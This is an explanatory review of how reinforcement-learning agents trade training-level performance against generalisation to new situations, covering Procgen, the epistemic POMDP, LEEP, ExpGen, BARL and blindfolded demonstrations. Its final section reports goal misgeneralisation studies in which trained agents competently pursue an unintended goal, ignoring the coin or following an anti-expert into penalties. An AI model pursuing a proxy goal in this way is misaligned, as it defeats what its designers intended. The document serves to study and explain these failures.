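# The trade-off between in-distribution performance and out-of-distribution generalisation in reinforcement learning

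## What reinforcement learning optimises, and what counts as a trade-off

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. An agent usually learns in one set of situations and then works in others. For example, a robot may practise in a simulator before moving to a real warehouse, and a chatbot may learn on one collection of questions and then answer different ones. Behaviour that earned reward in training can be useless or harmful in the new setting. Researchers therefore ask whether an agent that scores somewhat lower in training might behave better elsewhere, when the lower score is necessary, and how to train such an agent.

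### One mouse, many mazes

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), the probability of each starting state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward (1 for reaching the cheese, 0 for anything else). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

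A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. The policy may not have access to the whole state. For example, a mouse that sees only the squares next to it has to choose a direction without knowing where the cheese is.

The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, here one run through one maze. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that comes after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A mouse therefore gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

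One maze layout with one position of the cheese is a level, written θ. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the expected return of a policy in that level is

V(π; θ) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The expectation is there because both the policy and the maze may involve chance. Training normally uses many levels. Murphy's example is a video game that generates a new level at random for each episode. A level distribution, Λ, assigns each level a probability, and the expected return over the distribution is the average of the returns in the single levels, each weighted by its probability:

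V(π; Λ) = Λ(θ₁)V(π; θ₁) + Λ(θ₂)V(π; θ₂) + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the highest V(π; Λ), where Λ is the training distribution. Levels that never occur in training have no weight in this sum, and rare levels have very little. A mouse that fails completely in one maze out of a hundred loses about a hundredth of its score.

### New levels and new distributions

In-distribution performance is V(π; Λ) for the training distribution, and out-of-distribution performance is the same quantity for a different distribution. The two are easy to confuse because a level the agent has never seen can still come from the training distribution.

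*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels. The usual procedure is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. Nearly all the test levels are new, but the 200 training levels are a random sample from the same range. An agent that does badly on the test has probably memorised too much about its training levels, and training on more levels from the same generator should help. Moving from a simulator to a physical robot is different, because extra simulated levels are never a sample of the real world.

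Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction outside reinforcement learning. A translation program trained on United Nations documents is still in-distribution when it translates new ones, but it is out-of-distribution when members of the public send it chattier text, or just longer sentences.

Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly all the mouse's training mazes. A new maze with the cheese in that corner tests whether the mouse has learned to find its way around. A set of mazes with the cheese mostly elsewhere changes the distribution and tests whether the mouse has learned to look for cheese.

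*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change when a test is out of distribution: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. The mouse might start in another place, see through fog, slip when it tries to turn, find that doors now lock behind it, or get nothing for cheese and something for bread. Wibowo and colleagues stress that good results under one of these changes do not establish good results under the others. An out-of-distribution score therefore means little unless we know what changed. Arjovsky prefers to score a system by its worst result over a family of possible test distributions. This removes the need to guess which one will occur, but the hardest distribution can dominate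 the score.

### Gap, failure and trade-off

The generalisation gap is a policy's expected return on the training levels minus its expected return on the test levels. A policy fails in new situations when it scores low in them, whatever it scored in training. A trade-off is a relation between policies. It exists when, among all the policies a method can reach, a better out-of-distribution score can only come with a worse in-distribution score. People often take evidence for one of these three things as evidence for another, and a small worked example shows why that is a mistake.

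In this example, a mouse in a maze sees only the neighbouring squares, and γ = 0.99. The cheese is in the corner in 95 per cent of training mazes but only 5 per cent of mazes in the new distribution. The mouse can follow any of four hypothetical policies.

- The corner-only mouse reaches the corner in 15 steps and stays there, cheese or no cheese.
- The corner-first mouse does the same but searches the rest of the maze if the corner is empty, and finds the cheese at step 75.
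- The sweeping mouse searches corridor by corridor from the start. It reaches cheese in the corner at step 30 and cheese anywhere else at step 40.
- The wandering mouse moves at random and, to keep the sums simple, finds the cheese at step 200 wherever it is.

| Policy | Training distribution | New distribution | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-only | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.77 | No |
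| Corner-first | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Sweeping | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Wandering | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 | No |

(The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.) A policy lies on the frontier if no other available policy does at least as well on both scores and better on one of them. Corner-first and sweeping are both on the frontier. Choosing between them involves a real trade-off, because switching from corner-first to sweeping lowers the score by 0.10 in the training distribution and raises it by 0.18 in the new one. The switch improves the average score if more than about 36 per cent of the mazes the mouse will meet come from the new distribution.

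The corner-only mouse lies below the frontier, because corner-first beats it on both scores. It is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, even though it has the widest gap and the worst failure in the table. It could improve both scores by learning to keep searching when the corner is empty. This would raise its score by 0.45 in the new mazes but only 0.02 in training, so a training run that stops slightly short of the best score can easily end before the mouse learns to do it.

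The wandering mouse has no gap and is nearly useless. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies, and they recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They add that someone who has to put an agent into an unfamiliar setting might prefer one with a lower test score and a smaller gap, because its results are less likely to differ greatly from its training performance.

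The frontier depends on which policies are available. If the mouse could see the whole maze, one policy would take it straight to the cheese every time and get the best result on both scores, so there would be no trade-off. A larger network or longer training can also move the frontier. Kirk and colleagues note that methods which aim to shrink the gap may lower the training score while raising the test score. Such a result is consistent with a trade-off but does not prove one, because an untried policy may beat both of the policies being compared.

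### Regret, entropy and KL divergence

A low return can result from a bad policy or a hard level. Regret distinguishes the two by measuring how far a policy's expected return in a level falls short of the best that any policy could achieve there. If the cheese is 10 steps from the start, away from the corner, the best possible return is 0.90. The corner-first mouse gets 0.47, so its regret is 0.43. In a huge maze with the cheese 100 steps away, a mouse that walks straight to it gets only 0.37, but its regret is zero.

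Entropy measures how random a choice is. For action probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it equals −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), in bits if the logarithm has base 2. At a junction with four exits, a mouse that picks each exit equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. A mouse that takes one exit 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent has an entropy of about 0.24 bits, and a mouse that always takes the same exit has an entropy of 0. An entropy bonus is extra reward for keeping entropy high, commonly used to make the agent keep trying alternatives during training.

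Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence of p from q is p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …. Suppose an old policy turns left or right at a fork with equal probability and a new one turns left 90 per cent of the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.53 bits, but the divergence of the old from the new is 0.74 bits, so the order matters. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the divergence of the new from the old is infinite.

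*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training method that alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and using that experience to make the more rewarding actions more likely. In each round, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20 per cent. If turning left had a probability of 50 per cent and worked out well, there would be no incentive to raise it above 60 per cent in that round, though many rounds could raise it close to 100 per cent.

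### Language models as agents

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), given the text so far. A pretrained model has learned to do this from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, such as a few thousand worked solutions to algebra problems. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives reward for the good ones.

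Most reinforcement learning for language models also treats generating text as a Markov decision process, according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025). In the simplest version, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Each prompt corresponds to a level.

Murphy gives an example small enough to run from a laptop. A model has up to four turns to guess a secret number between 1 and 10. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If it runs out of turns, the reward is lower the further its last guess was from the number. Twenty rounds of fine-tuning raised the average reward from 0.8 to 1.0, and the entropy of the policy fell as the model specialised. The same game with new secret numbers is in-distribution, but a request for a poem is out-of-distribution, and the reward in the guessing game doesn't measure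 how fine-tuning affected the model's poems.

The main difference from the mouse, which knew nothing before training, is that a pretrained model already has abilities that fine-tuning can damage. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), a study of how a student model learns from teacher models, distinguishes keeping the starting model's out-of-distribution performance from improving on it. For example, if a model solves 60 per cent of a set of programming problems both before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, it has kept its programming ability, but what it learned has not generalised to programming. If it solves only 50 per cent afterwards, it has lost some of that ability. Only this loss could be part of a trade-off with mathematics performance, and even then one would have to check that no other way of fine-tuning achieves the same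 improvement in mathematics without it.

### Who would accept a lower training score

An operator who will use an agent only under its training conditions has no reason to give up any of the training score. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data does have a reason, as does a car company that trained in a few cities and sells in many. Both examples are adapted from Kirk and colleagues, who also note that some users care more about guarantees on performance after training than about the highest expected performance. Such a user might give up some of the training score for a higher score in the new conditions, as in the switch to the sweeping mouse, or for the more modest goal of a system that does no damage in conditions it can't handle.

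*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early statement of the more modest goal. Its running example is a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and if the office has pets, which the robot has never encountered, it may try to wash them with soap. The paper calls for a model that "performs reasonably" on a new distribution, meaning that it often does well there and can detect when it is doing badly, so that ideally it can act conservatively or ask a person. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, says that systems should be robust to such changes "or at least fail gracefully".

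Expected return reflects the harm a failure causes only if the reward does. None of the four mice can break anything, so a low score just means that the mouse reached the cheese late or not at all. A cleaning robot that stops and waits for help may earn the same zero as one that has put soap on the cat, unless the designer penalised that in the reward. For a robot like that, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores can leave out whether it fails safely, which is what the operator would be paying for.

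Amodei and colleagues proposed taking a speech recogniser that is overconfident on noisy or accented speech and fixing the overconfidence "without harming performance on the original training set", so they did not assume a trade-off. This is possible if the recogniser is below the frontier, but one already on the frontier would lose some accuracy on the original speech.

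## Why the best policy in training can be the wrong one in new situations

The mice in the worked example had to search because they could see only the neighbouring squares. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent with a perfect view of the current state also lacks information it needs. It has trained on a limited number of levels, and many sets of rules fit those levels but differ on the ones it has not seen, so it does not know which environment it is in. To act well under this uncertainty, the agent has to check, hedge and switch plans when one fails, which gains it nothing in levels it has already learned.

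### The zookeeper

One of their examples is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read the zoo's map and go straight to the right enclosure, or it can peek into enclosures until it sees an otter. Suppose peeking works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. Map-reading works every time in the training zoos, where the robot has practised a lot with each map, but only 80 per cent of the time in new zoos, because it sometimes misreads their maps.

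Training selects map-reading because it scores 5 percentage points higher than peeking there, but in new zoos it scores 15 points lower. If a share p of the robot's future visits are to new zoos, map-reading succeeds at a rate of 1 − 0.2p, which equals peeking's rate of 0.95 when p is 0.25. An operator who expects more than a quarter of the visits to be to new zoos should prefer the robot that peeks, despite its lower training score.

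The operator cannot work out the 80 per cent figure from the training score, because map-reading would have scored 100 per cent in training whether it later worked in 99 per cent of new zoos or in 20 per cent. They can estimate it by keeping a few zoos out of training, but only if those zoos resemble the ones the robot will encounter later.

### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent does not see the whole state. In most card games, for example, a player can't see the other players' hands, which are part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues treat what the agent doesn't know about its environment as another hidden part of the state, and call the result the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge").

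Let M be a complete description of an environment, including how it behaves in levels the agent has never visited, and let D be everything the agent experienced in training. The prior, P(M), gives the probability of each M before training, and Bayes' rule updates it to the posterior, P(M | D), which gives the probability of each M given D. At the start of each episode in the epistemic POMDP, an M is drawn at random from the posterior, and the environment follows that M until the episode ends. The agent sees the state at each step but never sees M.

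Proposition 5.1 of the paper says that if the true environment came from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time is exactly its expected return in this game:

expected test return of π = P(M₁ | D) V(π; M₁) + P(M₂ | D) V(π; M₂) + …

The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a conditional expectation. The formula resembles the ordinary training objective, which averages V over levels. But the epistemic POMDP gives weight to every environment that training has not ruled out, not just the levels that occurred in training.

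In a fully observed Markov decision process, at least one optimal policy picks a fixed action in each state and ignores the past. In a partially observed one (a POMDP), the best policy usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory may need to randomise its actions. If an algorithm treats its training levels as a fully observed problem, nothing steers it towards either of these kinds of policy.

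*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classes the epistemic POMDP as a special case of an older standard model, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which an agent learns about its environment while acting in it. The epistemic POMDP focuses on performance at test time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes it from meta-reinforcement learning, where the task varies from one episode to the next. In the epistemic POMDP there is only one true environment, but the agent cannot rule out others. The same paper describes the approach as "ambiguity-neutral". It averages over the candidate environments, so a policy that does very well in nine of them and disastrously in the tenth can still rank first.

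### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothes in ten categories, and guesses its category. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode.

The agent in the experiment was trained with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the return of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Its policy gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so on a new picture it is either right at once or wrong for the rest of the episode. The experiment compared this agent with two variants. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries the categories in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training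 pictures, but the original agent did worst on new ones. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, points out that even random guessing eventually finds the right category.

Here M is the correct labelling of every possible picture. Training determines the labels of the pictures the agent has seen but only partly constrains the rest.

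Elimination needs a memory of past guesses. A policy without one has to use the same probabilities at every attempt, and it is possible to work out the best ones. Suppose that label i is correct with probability pᵢ and that the policy guesses it with probability gᵢ. If i is the correct label, the policy needs 1/gᵢ attempts on average, of which all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

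p₁/g₁ + p₂/g₂ + … − 1

The gᵢ must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another makes no difference, so pᵢ/gᵢ² is the same for every label. Therefore gᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, and the minimum is (√p₁ + √p₂ + …)² − 1.

Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. The best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so it guesses "shirt" 57 per cent of the time and "coat" 43 per cent.

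| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | None in 64% of cases, endless in 36% |
| Each label half the time | 1.00 |
| In proportion to probability (64 : 36) | 1.00 |
| In proportion to square root (57 : 43) | 0.96 |
| Elimination: "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

Most of the benefit comes from memory. A random policy with the best probabilities does only slightly better than one that tosses a coin, though any of the random policies does far better than a policy that never succeeds.

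The square-root rule need not reduce performance on the training pictures. If the agent has memorised that a picture is a shirt, then p is 1 for "shirt" and 0 for "coat", and an agent following the rule guesses "shirt" every time. Performance falls when the policy cannot distinguish memorised pictures from uncertain ones and has to treat them alike. It would then guess "shirt" only 57 per cent of the time for a shirt it saw in training, and make 0.75 wrong guesses on average when it could have made none.

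### Why being right almost everywhere is not enough

Several propositions in an appendix to the paper rule out simpler solutions. Proposition B.1, for instance, shows that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the environments that training has left open and still generalise badly. Imagine 100 equally likely candidate zoos, each with a button. In 99 of them, pressing the button wastes a step, for a reward of −1. In the remaining one, it opens a gate worth 1,000. Never pressing the button is optimal in 99 of the zoos but earns 0 on average, while a robot that tosses a coin to decide earns about 4.5 on average.

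According to Proposition B.2, the best policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Peeking is one such action. In any particular zoo, the robot would do better to go straight to the otters, so peeking is best only when the robot does not know which zoo it is in. A designer therefore cannot find the best policy by solving each candidate environment separately and choosing actions by majority vote, because none of the solutions includes peeking.

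A third simple fix is to make the agent somewhat random everywhere, as an entropy bonus does. According to Proposition B.4, this can fail too if the randomness doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about. Suppose the way to the otters passes eleven forks, and a wrong turn sends the robot back to the start. The robot knows the correct turn at ten of the forks and has no idea about the eleventh. If it always takes the correct turn at those ten and tosses a coin at the eleventh, it needs two attempts on average. If it has to deviate from its preferred turn with the same probability at every fork, it needs nearly sixteen on average, even at the best probability, which is one in twelve.

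### LEEP

The paper's algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), uses a crude substitute for the posterior over all possible video games, which nobody can compute. It trains several policies, each on its own random subset of the training levels, and treats their disagreements as a sign of what the training levels leave uncertain.

LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, and the combined policy goes left 53 per cent of the time. If both policies strongly favour left, so does the combination. PPO trains each policy to maximise its return on its own levels minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the combination. The penalty makes the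 policies more similar wherever this reduces their reward only slightly.

Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games (Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball) and compared it with ordinary PPO. LEEP scored higher on new levels, and its training scores matched or beat PPO's. In a harder test with only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from, but LEEP's score didn't collapse in this way.

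This result was notable in 2021 because other methods had made little progress on Maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, credit LEEP with the first substantial improvement in generalisation on the game. They also retested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, using its original code and settings, and the results were much less favourable. After 25 million steps of training, LEEP scored 3.2 on new levels of StarPilot, against 24.9 for PPO, and 0.5 on BossFight, against 7.4. Its scores on the training levels of those games were just as poor, so it had failed to learn the games rather than traded training performance for generalisation.

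### Exploring on purpose

LEEP has a weakness that Proposition B.2 predicts. Each of its policies learns to do as well as possible on its own levels, so none of them learns to peek. When the policies choose different actions, the combined policy picks among those actions more or less at random, which is a slow way to explore a maze.

Zisselman and colleagues' method, ExpGen, trains an extra policy that ignores the game's reward and is instead rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the episode. This exploring behaviour carries over well to new levels. With 200 training mazes, the explorer's score dropped by only 1.7 per cent on new mazes, whereas the score of a policy trained to reach the cheese dropped by 38.8 per cent. An agent can memorise the route to the cheese in a known maze, but a habit of visiting every corridor is much less likely to depend on one maze's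 layout.

ExpGen also trains ten ordinary reward-seeking policies. If enough of them agree on an action (six, in Maze), the agent takes it. If not, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of the ten agree again. The method solved 83 per cent of new mazes, against a previous best of 66 per cent. Replacing the explorer with random actions lowered the test score from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, between PPO's 5.6 and LEEP's 6.6.

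The same paper gives scores for some of the games after 50 million training steps. Each cell below shows the score on the training levels, followed by the score on new levels.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.5 / 5.8 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 9.7 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 8.0 / 2.5 | 6.9 / 4.4 | 9.6 / 6.9 |
| BigFish | 14.2 / 3.8 | 8.8 / 5.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 8.9 / 3.7 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 8.7 / 3.8 |
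| Miner | 12.9 / 8.8 | 1.9 / 0.8 | 12.5 / 9.5 |

LEEP does worse than PPO in training and better on new levels in Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, but this doesn't establish a trade-off in any of the three games. In Heist, ExpGen beats both methods on both scores. Among PPO, LEEP and ExpGen in BigFish, a higher score on new levels comes with a lower score in training. But IDAAC, a method that discourages the agent from relying on irrelevant features of the picture, scored 21.8 in training and 18.5 on new levels with half as many training steps, so the other three were far below the frontier. In Dodgeball, the difference of 0.9 on new levels is not much larger than the variation between runs.

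The Procgen scores also do not measure how well an agent performs when the kind of level changes, because the new levels are still in-distribution.

ExpGen's exploration at test time can also be harmful. A mouse that explores a dead end loses only a few seconds, but a zookeeper who opens doors to find the otters may open the lions' door too. Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some settings a single wrong action can lead to disaster, and that an agent there should be careful about exploring at test time.

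### Memory, demonstrations and rival explanations

Giving an agent a memory and training it as usual is not enough to teach it a process of elimination that works in new situations. Zisselman and colleagues tried this on mazes in which the agent could see only its own position, with the walls and the goal hidden. After training on 128 mazes, an agent with memory solved 85 per cent of them but did no better than a random policy on new ones. It had learned to bump into walls to work out which of the 128 mazes it was in, then follow the route for that maze. This strategy works well when the maze is one of those 128, but training never required the agent to handle any others. In the ordinary Maze game, where the walls and the goal are visible, adding memory to PPO did not improve the score on new levels, which went from 5.6 to 5.4.

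An agent can also learn to explore from the examples it copies. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people solving tasks with part of the view hidden, then trained a policy with memory to copy them. The policy received the full view. In Maze and Heist, policies that copied these players scored about as well on the training levels as policies that copied players with the full view, and better on new levels.

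The larger effect was on a robot arm that fits pegs into matching holes. The arm trained on a square and a star and was then also tested on a plus and an ellipse. After copying sighted operators, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with the training shapes and less than 20 per cent of the time with the new ones. After copying operators who had to feel their way in because a mask hid the shape of the hole, it succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time with all four. The masked operators worked more slowly, but the robot improved even on the training shapes, probably because small errors in lighting and control disrupt a policy that depends on a perfect view. However, the robot got worse on both training shapes when the experimenters replaced the mask with so much visual noise that the operators themselves failed 40 per cent of the time.

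According to a theorem in the same paper, the shortfall from optimal performance grows with the demonstrator's own errors plus a term proportional to √(I/m), apart from terms that depend on how well the training procedure copies the demonstrations. Here m is the number of tasks demonstrated, and I is the amount of information about the particular task that reaches the demonstrator. Halving I helps as much as doubling m. The blindfold does not reduce the demonstrator's reward if the demonstrator still completes every task and the reward depends only on completion. With a discounted reward, the slower route would reduce it slightly.

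Other methods improve generalisation by different means, which makes it harder to know how much of LEEP's improvement comes from the epistemic POMDP. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues train several new policies to copy one finished agent, using data from as much of the training levels as possible. Together, the copies generalise significantly better than the original agent, so some of LEEP's advantage may come from combining several networks. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agent explores during training by seeking out the states it is most uncertain about, because knowledge that is useless in one training level may be useful in a later one. This reduces the agent's ignorance before the test, whereas ExpGen helps it act while still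 ignorant, and an agent could do both.

### Language models that check their work

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply the argument to language models that reason step by step. Such a model can write out an attempt, detect that it is going wrong, and go back. They state in Theorem 4.1 that ordinary reinforcement learning provides no incentive for this, because the best policy on a training problem is to produce the right answer directly, and going back only uses up tokens.

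They confirmed this by training a model on mathematics problems with answers limited to 32 tokens, too few for real reasoning. The model learned to state the final answer immediately. It reached the same training accuracy as a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but generalised poorly to test problems. As with the FashionMNIST agents, training scores did not show which policy would generalise.

Their alternative, BARL, rewards the model for acting well across several candidate answers and for dropping a candidate once the evidence goes against it. In a toy task, the model earns a reward for producing the token in the prompt three times in a row within 29 tokens. The prompts are 0 and 1 in training and 2 in the test. With ordinary training, the model memorised 000 and 111 and failed on 2. BARL, which rewarded the model for trying new triplets, did well on both the training and test prompts. It did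 better still when the experimenters narrowed the candidates to 000, 111 and 222. The candidate list is in effect a prior, and it included the test answer from the start.

BARL's improvement on real mathematics is modest. Averaged over four sets of test problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.1 per cent with BARL and 63.5 per cent with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same problem. Adding a simpler reward for progress towards the right answer gave 64.5 per cent, so more than half of the gain does not depend on the Bayesian part of BARL.

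In theory, the benefit is far larger than that. Theorem 4.2 describes a family of problems in which an adaptive policy always succeeds, while the best non-adaptive policy succeeds with probability 1/2^(d−1), where d is the depth of the problem. At a depth of 11, that is 1 in 1,024. *ECHO* (2026) proves much the same for agents that gather evidence over several turns. In both proofs, though, the non-adaptive policy cannot use the feedback it receives. In *ECHO*, it knows only which turn it is on. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it reads everything it has written so far, and at test time nobody tells it whether an attempt was right. The theorems show how valuable feedback can be, but experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training leaves a model unable to use it.

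### When the price has to be paid

The zookeeper has to choose between 100 per cent in training and 95 per cent everywhere only if the robot must either always read the map or always peek. A robot that recognises its training zoos can read the map there and peek everywhere else, which gives it 100 per cent in training and 95 per cent in new zoos. This removes the trade-off, because the robot does at least as well as both simpler robots on both scores.

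Agents rarely recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly. Suppose the robot correctly treats 90 per cent of new zoos as unfamiliar, but also treats 10 per cent of its training zoos that way. It then succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time in training and 93.5 per cent in new zoos. It loses half a point in training and gains 13.5 points in new zoos, a far larger gain for each point lost than it would get by always peeking. How much an agent has to give up depends on how badly it confuses familiar situations with unfamiliar ones. ExpGen's results in Maze fit this account, since its ten policies mostly agree in mazes they know, and it scores higher than PPO in those mazes too.

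Sometimes the confusion is unavoidable, as it is for a mouse that sees only the neighbouring squares. In other cases the designer causes it by applying the same caution everywhere. Even if a robot could learn to recognise its zoos, training wouldn't reward it for doing so, because always reading the map also scores 100 per cent. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour the better policy, even though that policy would perform just as well in training.

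The deeper difficulty is choosing the prior. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in every training maze. One hypothesis is that it is always in the corner, and another is that it could be anywhere after training. Both predict the training data perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the odds were 9 to 1 before training, they are still 9 to 1 afterwards, however many mazes the agent sees. The epistemic POMDP specifies how to act given those odds, but neither it nor the training data determines what they should be.

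LEEP estimates the odds from disagreement between policies trained on different subsets of the training levels. This works reasonably well for mazes with unfamiliar walls. But if the cheese is in the corner in every subset, all the policies learn to go to the corner. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, they will all make the same mistake, without the disagreement that LEEP relies on.

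## How unreasonable behaviour is measured

The average return can hide how an agent fails, as with the cleaning robot that earns zero whether it waits for help or puts soap on the cat. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a simplified version of CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin on the right. The agent gains 5 points for collecting the coin and loses 5 points for falling into lava or running out of time. An agent that collects the coin in 80 levels out of 100 therefore averages 3 points, whether it stands still in the other 20 or falls into the lava.

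A heavier penalty for lava would give those two agents different scores, but successes can still offset catastrophes in the average. In a simpler grid environment from the same study, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering lava and 0 for running out of time. An agent that ends half its episodes at the goal and half in the lava therefore averages 0, the same as an agent that never moves.

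### Losing the ability or pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on a fuller version of CoinRun, with enemies and obstacles between the agent and the coin. The agent earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test it was at a random place that the agent could reach.

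The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, since the agents could earn it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in contrast to capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

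An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the experimenters also worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed the visible coin a little less often than this baseline, so the coin had some slight influence on them. (Even a few training levels with the coin elsewhere made the failure much rarer.)

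PPO trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much return to expect from each state. The actor learns from the critic's estimates, but Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value being at the end wall. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, yet the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. Even a critic that valued the coin correctly might therefore not produce an actor that goes to the coin.

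The formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One is that the policy is an "agent" pursuing some reward function R. The other is that it is a "device" d, which follows some rule without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over all R of p(τ | R) × the prior probability of R

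p_device(τ) = the sum over all d of p(τ | d) × the prior probability of d

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its return in the new environment is low and p_agent(τ) is on average greater than p_device(τ). Langosco and colleagues tested this definition in a small grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. One policy walked reliably to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability that it was an agent. Another policy had memorised a single path and got lost when its starting point changed, and its probability of being an agent was about 7 per cent.

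The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger. In CoinRun, the experimenters had to guess what the agent was pursuing and design a test for each guess, as they did with the permeable wall.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that does nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow. The experimenters then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned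 0 or 1. When the agent's view was turned upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a little further training. Otherwise they count the case as a capability failure.

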